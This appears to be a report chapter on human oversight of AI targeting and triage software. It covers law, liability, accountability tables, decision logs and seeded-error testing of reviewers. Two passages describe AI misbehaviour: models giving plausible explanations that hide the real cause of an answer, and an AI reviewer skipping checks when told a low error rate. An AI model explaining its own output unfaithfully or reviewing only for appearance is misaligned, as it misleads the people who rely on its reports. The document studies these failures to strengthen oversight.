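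By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text of 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. It was still a bill on that date, and the words "ultimate human responsibility" will have legal force only if they are in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

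### Britain and Australia

British and Australian commanders have the treaty duties that American commanders lack, but their governments' policies on AI are no more precise. According to an article in The Cove, a British policy from 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia's policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, follow certain values and have proportionate controls. The article finds no published Australian standard for what a commander must do when an AI recommends a target.

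It illustrates the gap with an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The recommendation comes from an ally's model, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has to ask whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. Australian law still applies to an Australian commander who uses American software. Two allies could therefore have different legal duties when acting on the same recommendation, and a tool designed for one might lack the checks the other needs.

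The Cove, a professional journal, proposes that the legal officer go through five questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. It also suggests repeating the legal review of targeting software when a supplier changes the underlying model. Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as one and whether an update calls for another review. The journal's proposals are not Australian policy, but they give the commander a more definite task than exercising "appropriate" oversight.

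### The European Union's rules for civilian systems

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" civilian systems, including many medical devices and software for emergency triage, but not systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It divides the work of human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it.

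| Article 14: the provider | Article 26: the deployer |
|---|---|
| Designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Gives the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Enables them to understand its limits and interpret its output | Follows the provider's instructions and monitors the system |
| Enables them to disregard or reverse its output, or stop it | Suspends use if it presents a serious risk, and reports serious incidents |
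| Enables them to remain aware of automation bias | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. Neither article sets a minimum review time. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough staff and time to do the job, although the Act does not specify this.

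These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under those dates, a hospital does not yet have to comply with Article 26.

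The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. They also argue that its focus on providers neglects causes in the design and the setting. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients one doctor sees in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to the current state of research.

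Enforcement would be difficult even with better standards. If a doctor accepts one wrong recommendation, an inspector cannot easily tell whether the doctor relied on the machine too much or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. The inspector would need a record of many of the doctor's decisions, showing how often the doctor accepted good and bad advice.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having a person approve decisions in name only. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

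In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This may be so even if a person signs the refusal. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim. A European insurer that did the same would find it hard to argue that its doctors had made the decisions.

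An officer who merely confirms a score therefore gives an organisation little protection under the GDPR. The rule is less helpful when an officer has the authority to refuse and tries to use it, but has too little time to consider the data. The guidance implies that her review may not count, but the GDPR sets no minimum review time.

### When a doctor follows or overrides the software

Patients who sue for negligence usually have to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and harmed them as a result. Following or overriding the software does not by itself settle whether the doctor was negligent. Courts consider what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation, including any emergency. Some American states protect emergency doctors further. In Texas, a patient suing over emergency care generally has to prove "wilful and wanton"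 negligence.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined the possible combinations of AI advice, medical decision and outcome. They concluded that doctors are safest from liability if they provide standard care, whatever the AI recommends. The law would then encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, and to ignore its advice in the unusual cases where it could help most.

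Jurors may see it differently. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave about 1,300 American adults a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, in others the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, and in one there was no AI. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

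| | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with having no AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment, found that doctors lowered their risk by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect them in the same way.

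This difference gives doctors a reason to defer. Suppose a radiologist cares only about avoiding a verdict against her, and p is her estimate of the chance that the AI is right. In the brain-bleed case, following the AI is safer for her if

(1 − p) × 0.50 < p × 0.73

which is true whenever p is above 0.41. If she thinks the AI has a 45 percent chance of being right, she should override it for the patient's sake, assuming the two mistakes are equally harmful, but follow it for her own. The effect is fairly small here. If a hospital punished wrong overrides four times as heavily as wrong acceptances, the limit would fall to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. A doctor who was almost 80 percent sure that the AI was wrong would then still have a selfish reason to follow it.

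Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong reduces blame but may not remove the imbalance. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient against a radiologist who overrode it fell from 73 to 49 percent in the brain-bleed case. When they said that only 1 percent of its all-clear results were wrong, the share siding against a radiologist who agreed with it fell from 50 to 34 percent. The two lower figures still give a limit of about 0.41. The error rates made less difference in the cancer case.

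The order of work seems to matter too. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. About 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if he looked once without the AI and again with it. Judging the case before seeing the advice could therefore protect the doctor in court as well as reduce copying, but it takes extra time.

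The participants in these experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most claims never reach a jury. The two lawsuits also concerned missed disease, so they do not show how jurors would judge a doctor who accepted a false alarm and gave a harmful treatment.

Doctors can also face criminal charges for serious negligence. In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had been covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed the boy's test results. She received a suspended prison sentence and lost her right to practise, which the Court of Appeal restored in 2018. The case did not involve AI, but she was convicted despite the staff absences and the computer failure.

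### One wrong approval in three places

Suppose an officer has one minute to decide, makes every check she has time for, and approves a wrong recommendation from software, and someone dies as a result. On a warship, she might approve an attack on a fishing boat. In a hospital, the software might misclassify heart failure as sepsis and recommend fluids that kill the patient.

| | American warship | British warship | Hospital in the EU |
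|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be punished? | Probably nobody for a war crime; the navy could discipline anyone who neglected a duty | Much the same, but the International Criminal Court could also try a war crime | The doctor only for a serious fault; the hospital or developer for breaking the AI Act, once its duties apply |
| Who pays? | The government, usually by choice | The government, if it broke the law of war, though families may still depend on voluntary payments | The hospital if its care was negligent; the developer if the software was defective |
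| Who must explain? | The navy, to its own investigators and to Congress | The navy, to its investigators and perhaps to a court under human-rights law | The hospital, to the family and to regulators |

The patient's family has a better chance of compensation than the fishermen's families, even if the doctor did nothing wrong. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The family would have to show that the software was defective and caused the death, but not that anyone had been careless. If technical complexity made the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume it. The companies behind Aegis, by contrast, did not have to defend their product at trial.

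The family may receive an incomplete explanation. The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain harmful decisions, but only for listed uses such as emergency triage, not for every medical device. The hospital may be able to say what the doctor saw and did, but not why the software confused heart failure with sepsis.

The result changes if the officer skipped a check. If the naval officer never looked at her receiver, the navy could charge her with neglecting her duty, and the families would have a stronger argument that the state had failed to take a feasible precaution. If the doctor never listened to the patient's chest, the hospital would probably have to pay for her negligence, and the developer could argue that she should share the blame.

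It is much harder to punish the person who chose a one-minute window or bought a system that nobody had tested properly. The admiral cannot be held liable under command responsibility if the officer committed no crime, and a negligence claim usually begins with what the doctor did at the bedside. The AI Act comes closest to covering these earlier decisions. Once Article 26 applies, a regulator could act against a hospital for assigning oversight to someone without the necessary training or support, even if that person made no mistake.

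## Assigning accountability in advance and testing the officer's role

The law seldom holds accountable the person who chose a one-minute decision window or sent a poorly tested system to sea. An organisation can do so itself if it records who is responsible for each part of the arrangement. It needs to do this before anything goes wrong, because after a death everyone involved has a reason to remember the division of work differently.

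### Who answers for what

The navy in the example has software that recommends attacks on fast boats and gives the officer 60 seconds to answer. Before a ship uses the software, the navy could fill in a table like this one and add the name of the person who holds each post.

| Part | Who answers | What they undertake | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data currency | Head of the intelligence data office | Every input carries its observation date, and expired entries stay out | An expired entry reaches the officer's screen |
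| Alarm threshold | Fleet operations commander | Sets the score at which the software recommends an attack, and writes down how many false alarms and misses to expect | There is no estimate, or the commander ignores results that are much worse |
| Approval for use | Admiral | Allows the software only in tested conditions, and answers for anything this table leaves out | Ships use it elsewhere, or keep using it after an untested update |
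| Staffing | Ship's captain | Puts a trained, rested officer at the desk and limits recommendations per hour | The officer works beyond the limit |
| Timeout default | Task force commander | The ship holds fire if the officer has not answered, and a separate rule covers a broken link | Nobody has tested the default, or officers do not know it |
| The officer's step | Officer on watch | Records a first judgement, reads the data's dates, checks the receiver and applies the rule for conflicts | She skips a step she had time for |

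Each person needs the power to carry out the duties assigned to them in the table. If headquarters controls the flow of recommendations, the captain cannot limit it, so that duty has to be assigned to headquarters.

The officer's duty covers only what she can do in a minute. The navy still needs to time trained officers doing the four listed steps under realistic conditions. If 20 of 100 rehearsals take longer than a minute, the navy has to drop a step or find more time.

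The admiral should also tell officers how often the software is wrong. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked another AI's drafts. When its instructions gave an error rate of 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave the true rate, it looked something up every time. A human officer may respond less mechanically, but she also has to decide how carefully to check a recommendation.

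### Does dividing accountability let everyone escape?

Naming six accountable parties can also give each of them someone else to blame. For example, the data office can say the officer should have noticed the date, and the officer can say the data office should have removed the photograph.

The missile-warning computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, had this kind of divided management in the 1970s. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts eight contractors and four US Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The commander asked three times, without success, for the programme to be managed nearby. GAO blamed delays on the fragmented management and on an order to use standard computers that did not suit the task. It attributed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to procedural and software faults, so divided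 management may not have caused them. NORAD later put its commander in charge of acquiring all its computers.

In the navy's table, the admiral is accountable for anything not assigned to someone else. The navy can test the table against hypothetical accidents, such as the earlier example in which a fishing crew had switched off its signal. No one in the table is assigned to learn local fishing habits, so the admiral must either learn them before approving those waters or give someone else the task.

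Overlapping duties need the same test. Gaube and colleagues tried a longer template on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

If the data office let through an expired entry and the officer ignored its date, both failed to do their jobs, and neither failure excuses the other. The objection still applies where nobody outside the chain of command can enforce the table against the admiral, because signing it does not ensure that anyone will open an inquiry.

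### The record of a decision

To apply the table after an incident, investigators need to know what happened during those 60 seconds.

| What to keep | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the officer saw it | A recording of the display from the first alert | Whether she could see contrary evidence |
| Age of each input | Radar 2 seconds, photograph 40 minutes | Whether the data office did its job |
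| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, threshold 0.90 | Whether engineers had tested this version |
| Time available and used | 60 seconds available, 41 used, two alerts waiting | Whether she had time for every step |
| Checks made | Opened the receiver after 22 seconds; no signal | Whether she skipped one |
| Reason given | "No conflict between sources" | What she relied on before anyone knew the outcome |

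Software can record everything except the officer's reason for approving or rejecting, which she should give in either case. She can choose it from a short list with one press, then add a fuller, timestamped account after her watch.

If several programs contribute to the recommendation, the record has to cover each of them. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) describe a record that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between software agents. Investigators could then see whether one program misidentified the boat or another misread a correct identification.

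Without such detail, a fault may remain unexplained. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack for a test had somehow entered the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. A complete record of the computers' inputs and settings would have given investigators more evidence, although an intermittent fault may not recur even when the record is complete.

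### Asking the model to explain itself

If an investigator asks a language model in the software why it recommended the attack, its reply is poor evidence, even if it is fluent and sensible. The model generates the reply after the event, from the question and the information it now has, and the reply may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation. If the navy has since updated the software, the reply comes from a different model. If a separate image classifier identified the boat, the language model may have no access to that classifier's workings.

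Even an explanation given with the answer can leave out what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that behaviour that would reveal a person's intentions or beliefs is not reliable evidence that an AI agent has them. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open whether machines have inner lives. They also point out that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. The officer's stated reason is therefore incomplete evidence too, and investigators should compare it with the log of what she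 opened and when.

To find out which inputs affected the software's recommendation, reviewers can rerun the stored version on the stored inputs, changing one input at a time. If the recommendation disappears when they remove a 40-minute-old photograph, the photograph affected it. If the software can give different answers to the same inputs, they need to run each change many times.

### What override rates leave out

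Organisations often judge human review by how often officers approve or override the machine's recommendations and how long they take. These figures are easy to collect, but they do not measure whether officers stop the recommendations they should.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. An officer who rejects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2 percent, and so does an officer who rejects 20 at random and catches only 0.4 errors on average.

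An override rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is a fair conclusion over many cases, but not over a few. If the software errs 1 percent of the time, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 recommendations contain no error (0.99⁵⁰), so even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject. For 500 recommendations the chance is below 1 percent, so an officer who has still rejected none is almost certainly missing errors. A high override rate doesn't prove that she is reviewing well either, since she may be rejecting good advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates.

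A review time can be too short for a proper check, but a longer time does not prove that the officer made one. An officer cannot complete a 25-second receiver check in two seconds, but one who takes fifty seconds may have been working carefully or distracted by a phone call.

Counting changed answers can also miss errors that people notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They flagged 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet they revised their own ratings at similar rates, 21 percent for planted errors and 17 percent for correct outputs.

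Similarly, measures of how much machine output people use may not detect heavier reliance under a deadline. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 software developers either one hour or four for a programming task with AI tools. They estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and what share of those steps the tools had saved. The share was 45 percent for the one-hour group and 31 percent for the four-hour group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much AI-written code they kept or in how demanding they found the work. The difference in code kept may have fallen short of significance only because the study was small, since the one-hour group kept about three times as large a share.

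More informative measures separate the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations the officer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones she rejects. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies with such objective measures, but 20 of them tested novices. To use these measures, a navy also has to know which recommendations were wrong, which it may never learn for decisions made at sea.

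### Planting errors and comparing results

Testers can solve that problem by planting wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, to see whether the officer catches them. In a simulator, they could mix 50 seeded errors with 450 correct recommendations. Some errors would label a fishing boat as an attack craft, and others would rely on an old photograph. The officer would have her usual 60 seconds for each recommendation and would not know which were wrong.

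If she rejects 40 of the 50 seeded errors, her catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 percent. She may miss as many as one error in three or as few as one in nine. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take around 250 seeded errors.

The test must also count the correct recommendations she rejects, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose she rejects 45 of the 450 correct ones, or 10 percent. The navy can then estimate what would happen with and without her over 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

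| | Wrong attacks | Justified attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 20 | 0 |
| Software with the officer | 4 | 98 |

She prevents 16 wrong attacks and blocks 98 justified ones. Her review therefore does more good than harm only if a wrong attack is more than about six times as harmful as failing to make a justified one (98 / 16). The navy should also test officers without the software, on comparable new cases, to learn whether the software improves their decisions.

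Airports have run seeded tests on a large scale. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners over four years. They found that roughly 100 images per screener were enough to compare screeners with minimal reliability, as long as the images were hard enough. They recommend higher reliability if a poor score can lead to compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took over 200 images on average.

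Screeners who did well on the projected images also did better when auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, but they caught a smaller share of the real items (79 percent) than of the projected ones. Some of the projected threats look artificial, which could make them easier to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimated that removing the kind that helped screeners would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The tests therefore remain useful, but a screener who scores 90 percent on them will not necessarily catch 90 percent of real threats.

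### What a calm test cannot show

People find targets less often when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. The simulator, where one in ten recommendations is wrong, may therefore overstate how well the officer would catch errors in work where one in fifty is wrong. Testers can lower the error rate to one in fifty, but they then need 2,500 recommendations to include 50 errors.

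Testers can also seed only the errors they think of. In early 1983, a tester would probably not have included a false missile alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

A simulator cannot reproduce the belief that a real attack has begun. Tired and frightened officers may check less, or world events may make them more willing to believe an alarm. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous at a time of serious tension with Moscow. A good test result shows that an officer can catch certain errors under test conditions, but a bad result is more conclusive, because an officer who misses errors in a quiet room is unlikely to catch them in a crisis.

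### The danger of testing on live systems

Planting errors in live work makes a test more realistic, but people may act on them. During the 1979 false alert, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. NORAD then built a site for developing and testing software away from the operational system.

A drill can itself cause a false alarm. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency began one by phoning warning officers and posing as US Pacific Command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawaii worker who sent false ballistic missile alert*. The recorded message began "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". One officer sent a missile warning to more than a million people. Colleagues told the FCC, the US communications regulator, that they had understood the call was an exercise.

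Seeding can also teach officers to dismiss a strange recommendation as another test. Extra practice has a drawback too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes work in which bursts of frequent targets improved the detection of rare ones but also increased false alarms.

Inserting fake threats into live work is reasonable at an airport because the machine immediately identifies the projected threat as fake, and the screener then examines the bag again without it. Elsewhere, testers need a reliable way to keep the officer's answer from triggering any real action, and someone who can cancel the test when a real case arrives. In an emergency department, even a harmless fake alert can take a doctor away from a patient. Missile-warning tests should run on a separate system.

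### Checklists and pass marks

Testing of this kind is expensive, so regulators may prefer checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what a checklist for the EU's oversight rules might include, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. An auditor can confirm both without learning whether the overseer catches any errors.

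Langer and colleagues see direct tests of performance as stronger evidence than a checklist, but they warn that such tests need specialists and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. For decisions that can kill, waiting for an unclear result is too late, because a useless review can pass a checklist with clear answers. A cheaper compromise would be to use the checklist everywhere and run seeded tests on a sample of officers before first use and after every major update.

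They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The navy should therefore choose its pass mark before the test. It might require officers to catch at least 80 percent of seeded errors and reject no more than 5 percent of correct recommendations. The officer in the simulator would barely meet the first requirement and would fail the second.

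### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Officers will report near misses only if an honest report does not end their careers. European aviation law calls this principle "just culture" and protects staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. The American reporting scheme waives penalties only if the pilot reports within ten days, and it does not cover accidents or crimes.

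Neil Johnston devised the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason later made widely known. The test is whether a colleague with similar training could well have made the same mistake in the same situation. Seeded tests provide some evidence of this. If 15 of 40 officers accept the same mislabelled boat in a simulator, an officer who does so at sea has probably made an ordinary mistake, and the navy should change the display or the training. If she skipped the receiver check because everyone on the ship does, the captain should also be questioned. An officer who knowingly approves targets without looking at them is reckless, even if every target turns out to be hostile.

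The Hawaii case is harder to classify. The officer said he had believed the attack was real, but the FCC could not interview him at first and so could not fully judge that claim. His colleagues had recognised the exercise, which makes his mistake look unusual. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, he had confused drills with real events before, and the agency fired him. If his account is true, he was unsuited to the post rather than reckless. The agency had kept him in it and allowed one person to send the alert alone. Top officials also resigned. According to AP's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*, the FCC's final report advised against using "this is not a drill" in exercises. Firing the officer without changing the script would have left the next officer open to the same mistake.

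### When to stop claiming human control

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective oversight described earlier from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

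For the navy, any of the following should be enough to withdraw the claim that the officer controls the attack:

- Trained officers regularly fail to finish their checks within the review window.
- Officers reject right and wrong recommendations at about the same rate. If they reject 12 of 50 seeded errors and 108 of 450 correct recommendations, that is 24 percent of each, and their approval carries no information about which targets are wrong.
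- A rejection does not stop the attack, because it arrives too late or a superior routinely reverses it.

After a major update, the navy should suspend the claim until it has tested officers with the new version.

The navy can then lengthen the window, add independent evidence or stop using the software for these decisions. To run the software without review, it needs much better evidence about the software. *Counting the Bandages* applies the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms. If skipping review is acceptable only below one error in 1,000, the navy needs about 3,000 error-free audits of the same kind of task. If the navy does drop review, it should call the system automatic, remove the officer's step from the accountability table and make the admiral answer for the attacks.
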